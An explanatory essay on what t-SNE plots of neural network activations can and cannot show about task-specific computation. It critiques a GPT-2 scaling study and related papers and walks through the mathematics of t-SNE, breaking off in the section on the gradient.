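# What t-SNE plots of neural network activations can and cannot show about task-specific computation

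## What these plots are and what they are said to prove

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. The intermediate numbers it produces are called activations. Researchers who study the inside of a network often record activations for many inputs and draw them as a scatter plot, with one point per input. Each recording may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they need a method to reduce it to two coordinates. A popular choice is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It places points on a plane so that near neighbours in the original data stay near each other.

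Researchers then usually colour the points by category. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), a paper on visualisation methods, describes this practice as common for the hidden layers of classification networks. When the inputs come from several tasks, the colour marks the task. If the colours form separate clusters, many researchers conclude that the network processes each task differently. That conclusion combines several claims of different strength, which are easier to separate with a published example.

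### Three tasks in GPT-2

Raja and Vats (2025) compared three versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They presented the work, *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, as a poster at a workshop of ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. The three versions differ mainly in their number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, lists 82 million for distilgpt2 and 124 million for gpt2, and Microsoft's model card for gpt2-medium lists 355 million.

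The prompts were synthetic and came from three tasks: judging sentiment, adding numbers and answering factual questions. For each prompt, Raja and Vats averaged the activations of the model's final layer over the prompt's tokens. They then plotted these averages with t-SNE at a perplexity of 3 (perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE treats as close to each point). They do not state how many prompts they used for the plot or for the accompanying numerical test.

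Raja and Vats saw partial overlap between the tasks in the distilgpt2 plot. In the gpt2 plot the clusters began to separate but still mixed at the edges, and in the gpt2-medium plot they were tight and well apart. They took this as a sign that larger models organise their representations more separably, and suggested that even small transformers begin to form "task-aware abstractions".

As a numerical test, Raja and Vats trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the task from the activations. Over ten random splits of the prompts into training and test sets, its average accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. Guessing among three equally common tasks would give about 33%. Raja and Vats say that accuracy improves consistently with scale and agrees with the plots. The gpt2-medium result does agree with the plots, but gpt2 scored below the smaller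 distilgpt2 even though gpt2's clusters looked cleaner.

The same paper has a second plot, with four tasks (sentiment, addition, grammar correction and plural forms) and a perplexity of 5. Here distilgpt2 had the compact, well-separated clusters, while the tasks overlapped in gpt2-medium. Raja and Vats read this overlap as evidence of "more expressive and abstract task encoding" in the larger model. So they took sharp clusters as a sign of abstraction in the first plot and blurred clusters as a sign of it in the second. Deciding which reading is right requires a more exact definition of "abstraction".

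### Tokens, layers, activations and projections

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the standard GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, represents each token by a vector (an ordered list) of 768 numbers, and has 12 layers. Each layer is a stage of the calculation that takes in the vectors for all the tokens and passes on an updated set. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer of a transformer updates a token's vector by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into scores for every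 possible next token.

An activation, then, is the vector that a layer or component produces for one input, or for one token of it. A prompt of ten tokens gives ten vectors of 768 numbers at each of gpt2's 12 layers, or 92,160 numbers in all. Raja and Vats kept only the last layer, $L$, and averaged over the $T$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{h}_t^{(L)}$$

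This leaves 768 numbers per prompt. Treating them as coordinates makes each prompt a point in 768-dimensional space, where points with similar coordinates are close together.

A two-dimensional projection gives each of those points a position on a flat page. This loses some information, and methods differ in what they preserve best. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A PCA plot uses the first two directions as its axes. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original 768 numbers, and de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that no other linear mapping to the same number of dimensions preserves more of the variance. The axes of a t-SNE plot have no such meaning, because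 the method adjusts the positions of the points directly. Researchers often use PCA first and then t-SNE. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of small transformers that predict grid patterns, used PCA to reduce 6,400 activations from 128 numbers each to 50, then t-SNE to reduce them to two.

A linear probe predicts the task from the activation vector. For each task, it computes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers and adds a constant, then predicts the task with the highest total. With three tasks, the probe has 2,304 weights and three constants. The researcher fits these to some of the activations, using their known tasks, and checks the predictions on the rest. Because the probe uses the full vectors, its accuracy is evidence separate from the plot.

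### Four claims

Researchers offer plots like these in support of four different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it would mean in the GPT-2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Activations from different tasks lie apart in the original space | The vectors for addition prompts are close to one another and far from those for sentiment prompts |
| Encoding | The task can be read off the activations | A rule fitted to some prompts correctly names the task of new ones |
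| Use | The network's later layers rely on that task information, so changing it changes the output | Altering whatever marks a prompt as addition changes the model's answer |
| Specialisation | Different parts of the network serve different tasks | Disabling certain components harms addition and spares sentiment |

Separability depends on the distances among recorded vectors, so a researcher with the vectors and their labels could check it without knowing anything about the network that produced them.

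The encoding claim goes further because it is also a prediction about prompts that nobody has run yet. It does not require wider gaps between groups of activations, since a probe can find a single direction along which two groups reliably differ even if they overlap along almost every other. In the GPT-2 study, the evidence for encoding is the probe's accuracy, which reached 73% in the best of the three models. This supports the claim only to a degree, because the probe still misidentified the task for more than a quarter of the test prompts. The probe could also have picked up a difference in wording, since addition prompts contain digits and film reviews mostly do not.

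To claim that a network uses information is to claim something about what the network does, beyond what a researcher can extract from it. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A model might clearly represent that a prompt asks for addition, yet compute the sum without using that representation. Even a simple probe that succeeds establishes only that the information is easy to extract. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the more optimistic view that a linear probe reveals features the model itself uses, whereas a more complex probe may infer features that the model does not use. That argument gives some reason to distrust complex probes, which can do part of the computation themselves, but it does not establish that the model uses what a linear probe finds. *What do your logits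 know?* (2026), a study of what a model's internal states and outputs contain, treats the distinction between available information and causal use as well established.

Showing specialisation requires comparing parts of the network, which the GPT-2 plots don't do. Within each model, all the prompts pass through the same layers with the same weights, and all the points come from the last layer. Even if the model relied on task information throughout, the same components could handle all three tasks, with the task as one more input. To support specialisation, a researcher would have to find a part of the network that matters for one task and much less for the others.

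Raja and Vats mostly make claims about encoding. They write that representations become "increasingly task-aware and linearly decodable with scale". "Linearly decodable" is almost exactly the encoding claim, but "task-aware" is looser, and readers could easily take it to mean that the model uses what it encodes. They move towards a use claim when they discuss the four-task plot, suggesting that the structure they see "may explain their stronger generalization to unseen prompt types". The "may" is appropriate because they did not alter any activations to see whether the output changed. They do not claim that different parts of the models serve different tasks.

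Other papers draw different kinds of conclusions from their plots. *Activations as Features* (2025), on automated essay scoring, makes an encoding claim. It found that activations for high-scoring and low-scoring essays fell in different regions of a t-SNE plot, and concluded that the activations had "strong discriminative power". *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) studies a small network that distinguishes the digits 4 and 9. Its two clusters looked the same after the researchers removed 95% of the weights, and they offered this as the explanation of why its performance survived. This is a use claim because it assumes that the network's output depends on the structure in the plot. The wording in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) comes close to a claim of specialisation. The researchers plotted activations from a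 vision-language model on six tasks and saw that some of the extra "latent" tokens they had added formed a compact cluster of their own. They suggested that these tokens had learned "specialized representations". However, the cluster separates kinds of token without assigning any part of the network to a task.

A more thorough study shows how easily the claims are confused, even when there is good evidence for one of them. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect whether a language model had answered a question correctly, on seven datasets ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. A probe trained on one dataset usually did much worse on another. The more two probes differed in direction, the worse they tended to transfer (the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59). In their t-SNE plot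 of the activations, most datasets formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. They took the plot as further confirmation that information about truthfulness depends on the task.

The transfer results support that conclusion. The clusters add less support than they seem to, because seven groups of activations could lie far apart and still have right and wrong answers separated along the same direction within each group. A single probe might then work for all of them. The plot is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' probe results, but on its own it would support only the claim that the groups are separable.

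### What the plots are good for

The plots are still useful. De Bodt and colleagues place them in exploratory data analysis, the stage of research when people look at data before they have a fixed hypothesis to test. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". In their own work, two-dimensional plots helped them notice clusters of retracted papers in a large collection of abstracts, and a common precursor of two cell types, without having to know in advance what to look for.

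A more modest and probably more common use of these plots is to check the data. De Bodt and colleagues list incorrect labels and duplicated samples among the problems found with such plots. In a plot like the GPT-2 one, an addition prompt mislabelled "sentiment" might appear as a dot of the wrong colour in the middle of the addition cluster, where a researcher could find it in seconds. Plots also let readers, who rarely download a dataset, notice something the authors missed.

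Unexpected groups within a known category can be informative too. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) examined how BERT, an earlier language model, represents sentence patterns such as the ditransitive ("she gave him a book"). In the middle layers, the t-SNE cluster for ditransitive sentences sometimes split into two or more smaller ones. Sentences from different patterns also appeared closer together when they shared vocabulary or a theme, which was harder to see in plots made with another method. The researchers had chosen their categories by grammar, and the plot gave them a reason to look at word choice as well.

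Raja and Vats give a small example of the same kind. In their four-task plot for gpt2, the grammar and plural prompts overlapped, and they suggested that the two sets might share syntactic cues. Anyone with the prompts could test this by rewriting one set and running the model again.

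## Choosing which activations become points

Before running t-SNE, researchers choose which activations to give it. Raja and Vats averaged each GPT-2 model's last-layer activations over the tokens in each prompt, so each prompt became one point. A different layer, method of combining tokens or distance measure could have produced different clusters from the same prompts.

### The layer

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used t-SNE to plot activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and all 28 layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They used GPT-4 to translate English maths and logic problems into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, ran all five versions through the models and recorded the activation at the last token. The points clustered by language in layers near the input and output, but the languages mixed in the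 layers between. Plots made with PCA and UMAP, two other methods for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane, showed the same pattern, so t-SNE alone did not create it.

Someone who plotted only one layer of Llama could report that the model processes each language in its own way if they chose an early layer, or that it processes all languages alike if they chose a middle one.

Shao and colleagues also measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. In Llama, the average similarity between the English and Chinese versions of the same logic problem was 0.58 at the first layer, 0.85 at the thirteenth and 0.36 at the last. For different problems in the same language, similarity fell and then rose, and was lowest in the middle layers. The researchers put the answer options before the question to make these patterns more pronounced,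 so the order of a prompt can affect the result.

They concluded that early layers turn language into abstract concepts, middle layers reason with those concepts, and late layers turn the result back into language. The tokens themselves could also explain the clusters in the early and late layers. An early activation still largely reflects the input token, and a late one largely reflects the next output token. Chinese and English tokens differ, so the languages could separate in those layers even if the model treated them identically in every other way.

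The same concern applies to plots of tasks, including Raja and Vats's last-layer plots. The next token should be a number after an addition prompt and a word such as "positive" after a sentiment prompt, so clusters in the last layer may partly reflect which words the answers use.

Layers also differ in what they retain. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on each layer of 25 language models to identify a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its grammatical form (such as past tense). In the smallest GPT-2 model they tested, the accuracy of a small neural-network probe for the base form fell from 83% at the start of the network to 8% at the end, while in GPT-2 Large it fell only to 55%. Accuracy for the grammatical form stayed above 80% throughout both models. A t-SNE plot of a late layer might therefore show clusters by grammatical form but not by base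 form.

### The tokens

Researchers usually get one point per prompt by keeping the last token's activation or averaging the activations of all the tokens. In models like GPT-2, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. The model also uses the last token's activation to predict the next token. However, this activation reflects what kind of token it is. If all the addition prompts end in an equals sign and all the reviews end in a full stop, a plot of last-token activations may separate the two groups because their last tokens differ.

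Averaging dilutes that effect but introduces another, because many language models produce a few enormous values, known as massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occur at a single token position and barely change from one input to another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the activation at that token has nearly the same size and direction across different tasks. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found values that were both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token in 20 of 24 recent open models.

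If a coordinate has the same large value at the first token of every prompt, averaging over tokens turns it into a measure of prompt length. Suppose the coordinate is 3,000 at the first token and close to zero at all the others. Its average is about 300 for a 10-token prompt and about 150 for a 20-token prompt. If most other coordinates differ by about 1 between prompts, this gap of 150 will outweigh them, and a task with short prompts will separate from a task with long ones. Leaving the first token out of the average removes the problem.

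It is unclear whether this happened in the GPT-2 study. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that the first token's activation has nearly the same direction in every text in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, but Raja and Vats averaged activations from layer 12.

Other researchers plot every token as a separate point, so token position can dominate the plot. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on a text version of a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt contains evidence about motion and colour, and a cue at the start determines which one the model should use to choose left or right. In a UMAP plot of the last layer, the points followed their position in the prompt and had no apparent relation to the cue, the evidence or the answer. Lin could still recover these variables from the activations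 with a classifier, so the activations contained information that the plot did not show.

The compact group of latent tokens in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* also comes from a plot of every token. The researchers ended each prompt with 16 latent tokens in which the model could store visual information. They plotted the last-layer activations of all latent, image and text tokens from 50 examples of each of the six tasks, and coloured the points by token type. Most latent tokens fell among the image tokens, outside the group that the researchers interpreted as specialised.

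Token type alone might produce such a group. Each of the 16 latent tokens enters the network as its own learned vector, which is the same in every prompt, and always comes after the question. The plot therefore contains 300 points for each token. Since each layer only adds to a token's vector, these points could stay close together even if the model never used the tokens. Colouring the points by latent token would help test this. If the compact group consisted of all the points for one or two tokens, it would mostly reflect token identity.

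The researchers had also trained a version of the model that could serve as a better control, with the same 16 tokens but no training stage that forced it to use them. On a task about locating objects, removing the tokens left this version's accuracy at 79.5%, whereas removing them from the main model cut accuracy from 83.6% to 76.2%. This is good evidence, much stronger than the plot, that the main model relies on its latent tokens. The researchers did not plot the control's unused tokens. If those tokens formed a similar compact group, the main model's group would not be a sign of specialisation.

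### Inputs, tokens or units

Recording one activation vector per prompt from one layer of gpt2 for 300 prompts gives a grid of 300 rows and 768 columns. Each row is one prompt's vector, and each column holds the values of one unit, meaning a fixed position in the vector. A researcher can plot the rows, which gives 300 points with 768 coordinates each, or the columns, which gives 768 points with 300 coordinates each. The two plots may look alike, but the first compares prompts and the second compares units.

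| Each point is | Two points are close when | What a cluster may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| An input | The network produces similar activations for two prompts | A task, or anything else its prompts share |
| A token | Two tokens have similar activations | A task, a word, a position, a token type or a single prompt |
| A unit | Two units respond in a similar way across the prompts | A set of units that are active for the same tasks |

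Plotting inputs helps show whether the network's activations separate them. Plotting units is a natural first step towards showing that parts of the network specialise, because it compares those parts. Researchers have plotted the units of a recurrent network and then disabled whole clusters to see which tasks suffered. Without the disabling step, a cluster shows only that its units tend to be active together.

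If a researcher colours each unit in a plot by the task that activates it most, and calculates its position from its responses to the same tasks, colour and position come from the same numbers, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. Using half of the prompts for the colours and the other half for the positions would at least rule out agreement due to noise. A single colour can also hide a unit's other roles. Lin found that after training on the decision task, one unit could carry information about several independent variables at once.

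### Scale and distance

t-SNE normally starts from the Euclidean distance between activations. For two vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ with $d$ coordinates, the squared distance is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Squaring favours large differences. One coordinate that differs by 20 contributes 400, as much as 400 coordinates that differ by 1.

Transformers often have coordinates that vary this much. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these outlier features, which affect a whole coordinate, from the much rarer massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel call the outlier features rogue dimensions. They measured distances between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, with and without the three most variable of the 768 coordinates. At layer 9 of GPT-2, the distances based on the other 765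 coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the full distances. They explained 97% at layer 11 and 33% at layer 12, so the size of the problem can differ greatly between layers of the same model.

These coordinates can affect the distances far more than they affect the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer, and the model's predictions hardly changed. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that removing some large values, called massive activations, can make a model worse.

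The problem is also worse in some models than in others, which makes it risky to compare their plots. Li and Subramani found that a single principal component accounted for at least 70% of the variance in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, while it took 284 components in GPT-2 Large and 187 in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured individual words rather than averaged prompts, and did not test distilgpt2 or gpt2-medium. Still, their result suggests another explanation for the differences Raja and Vats saw between model sizes. A few large coordinates may dominate the distances in one model and not in another, even if both encode the tasks equally well.

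One remedy is to standardise the activations. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the mean $\mu_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, both calculated over the whole sample:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Another option is to use cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. A small example shows how the measures differ. It has two addition prompts, $A_1=(10,1,0)$ and $A_2=(-10,1,0)$, and two sentiment prompts, $S_1=(10,0,1)$ and $S_2=(-10,0,1)$. The second and third coordinates identify the task, while the large first coordinate is unrelated to it.

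| Pair | Euclidean distance, raw | Cosine similarity, raw | Euclidean distance, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ (same task) | 20.00 | -0.98 | 2.00 |
| $A_1$ and $S_1$ (different tasks) | 1.41 | 0.99 | 2.83 |

With the raw numbers, $A_1$ is closer to a sentiment prompt than to the other addition prompt by both measures. Standardising the three coordinates reverses this because it gives them equal weight.

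We can now add 180 to the first coordinate of every prompt. This is roughly the average that Timkey and van Schijndel found for one coordinate in the last layer of XLNet, another language model, where the other coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.77. Both columns of Euclidean distances stay the same because the constant cancels out, but the cosine similarities all rise above 0.9999, and the two addition prompts become the most similar pair by a tiny margin. Cosine similarity therefore depends on how far the activations lie from zero, so switching to it does not reliably solve the problem.

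However, standardising magnifies coordinates that barely vary and may contain only noise, and it shrinks a real difference if a large coordinate distinguishes the tasks. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought the models' word similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer, which is a reason to try it, but they did not test whether it improves plots of tasks. Its effect also depends on the inputs. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity scores from LLaMA2 before and after standardising, and found a rank correlation of 0.96 for natural English sentences but 0.65 for neutral sentences. Plotting both versions takes little extra work, and a cluster that appears in only one of them depends on how the researcher weighted the coordinates.

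### The sample

The number of prompts from each task affects which points become neighbours. Suppose t-SNE is set to use about 30 neighbours for each point, and the sample contains 200 sentiment prompts but only 10 addition prompts. Each addition prompt has only nine other addition prompts to pair with, so most of its neighbours must be sentiment prompts, however far away they are. The task with more prompts also largely determines the mean and standard deviation used for standardisation.

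Twenty addition prompts that share a template and differ only in their numbers will probably produce similar activations in almost any language model. These near-duplicates may form a tight cluster that breaks up once the researcher varies the wording.

Plotting every token makes the sample look larger than it is. The 300 prompts in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* produced 4,800 latent points, plus points for all the image and text tokens. Tokens from the same prompt share its content, so they are not independent, and a cluster of hundreds of points might come from a few prompts. This dependence can also inflate a probe's accuracy if tokens are split at random, because the test set will contain tokens from prompts that are also in the training set. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all of a prompt's tokens in the same set.

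Separate prompts can still overlap in content. One of the six tasks in that study asks the model to match points between two photographs of the same scene. The researchers drew the questions from sequences of six photographs, each with ten usable pairs, and could create several questions from a pair. For the plot, they took the first 50 examples of each task instead of a random 50, so a few scenes might account for many of that task's points. For several tasks, they removed near-duplicate images shared between the training and test data, but this does not remove repetition within the test data.

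Repeated sampling is a simple way to check whether a few unusual texts produced a result. Chen and colleagues did this by drawing five random subsets of 1,000 texts for each of four models, keeping the mix of categories the same. The standard deviation of the largest activation was at most about 10% of its mean. A researcher could check a t-SNE plot the same way by drawing several samples with equal numbers of prompts from each task, keeping one token's activation or one average activation per prompt, and plotting each sample. Clusters that appear in only some of the plots may depend on a few prompts.

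## How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE takes the activations a researcher has chosen and assigns each pair of points an affinity, which is the probability that the two are neighbours. It then puts the points on a plane, computes a second set of affinities from their positions there, and moves the points to bring the two sets closer together. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (Hinton and Roweis, 2002) introduced the idea of matching neighbour probabilities, in a method known as SNE. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) kept the overall procedure but made the affinities symmetric, so that each pair has a single value, and used a different formula for affinities on the plane.

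### From distances to affinities

Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the activation vector of point $i$. t-SNE centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, on $\mathbf{x}_i$ and gives every other point a share in proportion to the height of the curve at that point's distance:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

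These shares are the conditional affinities of point $i$, and they add up to 1. A point's affinity to itself is zero. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets the width of the curve.

Suppose points $A$, $B$ and $C$ lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 9 from a point $O$, and that $2\sigma_O^2 = 2$. The heights of the curve are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.986, gives affinities of about 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011. $C$ is three times as far from $O$ as $A$ is, but its affinity is about 55 times smaller.

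The researcher does not set the bandwidth directly. The setting is the perplexity, which t-SNE defines through the entropy $H$ of a point's affinities:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_{j} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain we would be about which neighbour we would draw at random using these probabilities. In the example it is about 1.035 bits, so the perplexity is $2^{1.035}$, or about 2.05. A perplexity of $K$ means the draw is as uncertain as one from $K$ equally likely neighbours (Vladymyrov and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2013, *Entropic Affinities*). $O$ therefore has about two effective neighbours, which is consistent with $A$ and $B$ holding nearly all of the probability.

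For each point separately, t-SNE searches for the bandwidth that gives the perplexity the researcher asked for. A few values for $O$ show how the search works:

| $2\sigma_O^2$ | Affinity of $A$ | Affinity of $B$ | Affinity of $C$ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0002 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.373 | 0.011 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.163 | 2.78 |

A wider curve spreads the probability more evenly and so raises the perplexity, up to a limit of 3 here because $O$ has only three possible neighbours. Vladymyrov and Carreira-Perpiñán proved that exactly one bandwidth gives each perplexity in the allowed range, unless all the neighbours are equally far away. t-SNE can therefore find the bandwidth by binary search, trying a value, checking whether the perplexity is too high or too low, and halving the interval each time. For a perplexity of 2, $2\sigma_O^2$ would be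 about 1.8.

Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for the perplexity, and most current software defaults to 30. The choice can change a plot a great deal.

### A separate scale for every point

Because the bandwidth adapts to each point, t-SNE discards information about how spread out the activations are. If we multiply every distance in the example by 10, the squared distances become 100, 200 and 900. For the same perplexity, the search now returns $2\sigma_O^2 = 200$ instead of 2, and the affinities come out exactly as before. (Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves them unchanged too, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, discuss.)

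t-SNE evens out density within a single plot. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, generated two clusters of points, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. It expanded the dense cluster and contracted the sparse one because its affinities adjust for local density. Dimensionality reduction doesn't explain the change, since the original points were already two-dimensional.

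A t-SNE plot can therefore show near-identical addition prompts and much more varied film reviews as clusters of similar size. Plots of different models can hide differences in spread in the same way. The tight clusters in Raja and Vats's gpt2-medium plot are poor evidence that the original vectors are close together, and the total spread of a model's activations has no effect on its plot.

Giving each point its own bandwidth can produce a better plot than using one bandwidth for all points. Vladymyrov and Carreira-Perpiñán compared the two approaches in a related plotting method, using 720 photographs of ten rotating objects. With separate bandwidths, the plot separated the objects and kept each one's photographs in order of rotation. With a shared bandwidth, it did neither. The same curve was too wide for some photographs and too narrow for others, so their effective numbers of neighbours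 varied widely.

### One affinity per pair

Conditional affinities can be asymmetric. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ lie in perpendicular directions from $O$, and the squared distances from $C$ to $O$, $A$ and $B$ are 9, 10 and 11. $O$ is then $C$'s nearest neighbour. With a perplexity of 2.05 for both points, the affinity from $C$ to $O$ is about 0.735, but the affinity from $O$ to $C$ is only 0.011.

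t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points, $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

For $O$ and $C$ this gives $(0.011 + 0.735)/8$, or about 0.093. The affinities of all the pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average to handle outliers. With one bandwidth for the whole dataset, a point far from everything else would have tiny affinities to all the others, and its position on the plane would hardly affect the result. Averaging guarantees that each point's affinities add up to more than $1/2n$, so an outlier's position matters too. An isolated activation therefore keeps a substantial affinity to its nearest points, however distant they are.

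### The crowding problem

SNE also used a Gaussian on the plane, with one fixed width for all points. The points in its plots tended to bunch up in the middle, with little space between groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem, and it happens because the plane has too little room to spread the points out.

In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. A plane also has less room for distant neighbours. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, while doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If points fill the ten-dimensional space evenly, then for every neighbour within distance $r$ there are about 1,023 more between $r$ and $2r$. At the same spacing, the matching ring on the plane has room for only three per nearby neighbour.

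A plot that shows small distances accurately has to place moderately distant points much too far away. In SNE, each of those points then exerts a slight pull back towards the centre. There are so many of these pulls that they crush the points together and stop gaps from forming between natural clusters. An earlier remedy added a slight repulsion between all pairs of points. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that it usually improved on SNE but was tedious to optimise, because if two halves of a cluster drifted apart early on, no force remained to bring them back together.

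t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the plane with a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in its name comes from. If $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the position of point $i$ on the plane, the second set of affinities is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert \mathbf{y}_k-\mathbf{y}_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The numerator of this fraction is the pair's score before t-SNE divides by the total. Two points at a distance of 1 score $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, and two points at a distance of 3 score $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, a fifth as much. SNE's Gaussian, $e^{-d^2}$, gives 0.368 and 0.00012 for the same distances, a ratio of almost 3,000. The t-distribution falls much more slowly as distance grows, so statisticians say it has heavier tails.

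A slower fall means that a point has to move further away to reach a given low affinity. We can see how much further by returning to $O$. If we put $A$ at a distance of 1 on the plane and try to match only $O$'s conditional affinities, the other two points need these distances:

| Neighbour of $O$ | Original distance | Distance on the plane with SNE's Gaussian | Distance on the plane with the t-distribution |
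|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $B$ | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.52 |
| $C$ | 3.00 | 2.24 | 10.40 |

The two near neighbours barely move, but $C$ goes from three times as far away as $A$ to more than ten times. A real plot has to fit every pair at once, so its distances will not match these exactly. The stretching is deliberate and produces much of the white space that makes t-SNE plots easy to read. The width of a gap is therefore a bad guide to the distance between two groups of activations.

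In the original t-SNE paper, van der Maaten and Hinton wrote that two or three dimensions cannot fully represent data that truly varies in many, and no choice of curve changes this. They also expected t-SNE to do worse on such data, because it relies on straight-line distances between near neighbours, which can mislead when the data curves sharply. They suggested running t-SNE on the output of a neural network that had already learned a simpler description of the data, such as an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Plotting a network's activations is close to this use, but they wanted a better picture of the data and drew no conclusions about how the network worked.

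### The cost of a bad match

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The cost $C$ is zero if every $q_{ij}$ equals its $p_{ij}$, and positive otherwise. It penalises separating close neighbours more than placing distant points together. Suppose a pair of close neighbours has 0.1 of the total affinity in the activations but only 0.001 in the plot, while all the other pairs keep their relative proportions. With natural logarithms, $C$ is about 0.37. If a distant pair instead has 0.001 in the activations and 0.1 in the plot, $C$ is about 0.10.

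The penalty for separating true neighbours is therefore larger than the penalty for placing unrelated points together. Hinton and Roweis point out that the second mistake is still penalized, because it wastes probability that other pairs could have used. Van der Maaten and Hinton add that t-SNE repels dissimilar points that end up close together much more strongly than SNE did. Still, when the plane has no good place for a group of points, putting them beside unrelated ones can give the lowest total penalty. An overlap between two tasks in a plot may come from such a compromise, so a researcher should check the original distances before concluding that the network represents the tasks similarly.

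### Attraction and repulsion

To reduce the cost, t-SNE starts the points at random positions packed closely around the centre of the plane and moves them by gradient descent. At each step it calculates how the cost would change if it nudged each point, then shifts every point in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The gradient for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mathbf{y}_i} = 4\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,w_{ij}\,(\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert^2}$$

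Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the gradient to a set of springs between the points. Each gradient step pulls two points together if their affinity is higher in the activations than on the plane ($p_{ij} > q_{ij}$) and pushes them apart if it is lower ($p_{ij} < q_{ij}$).

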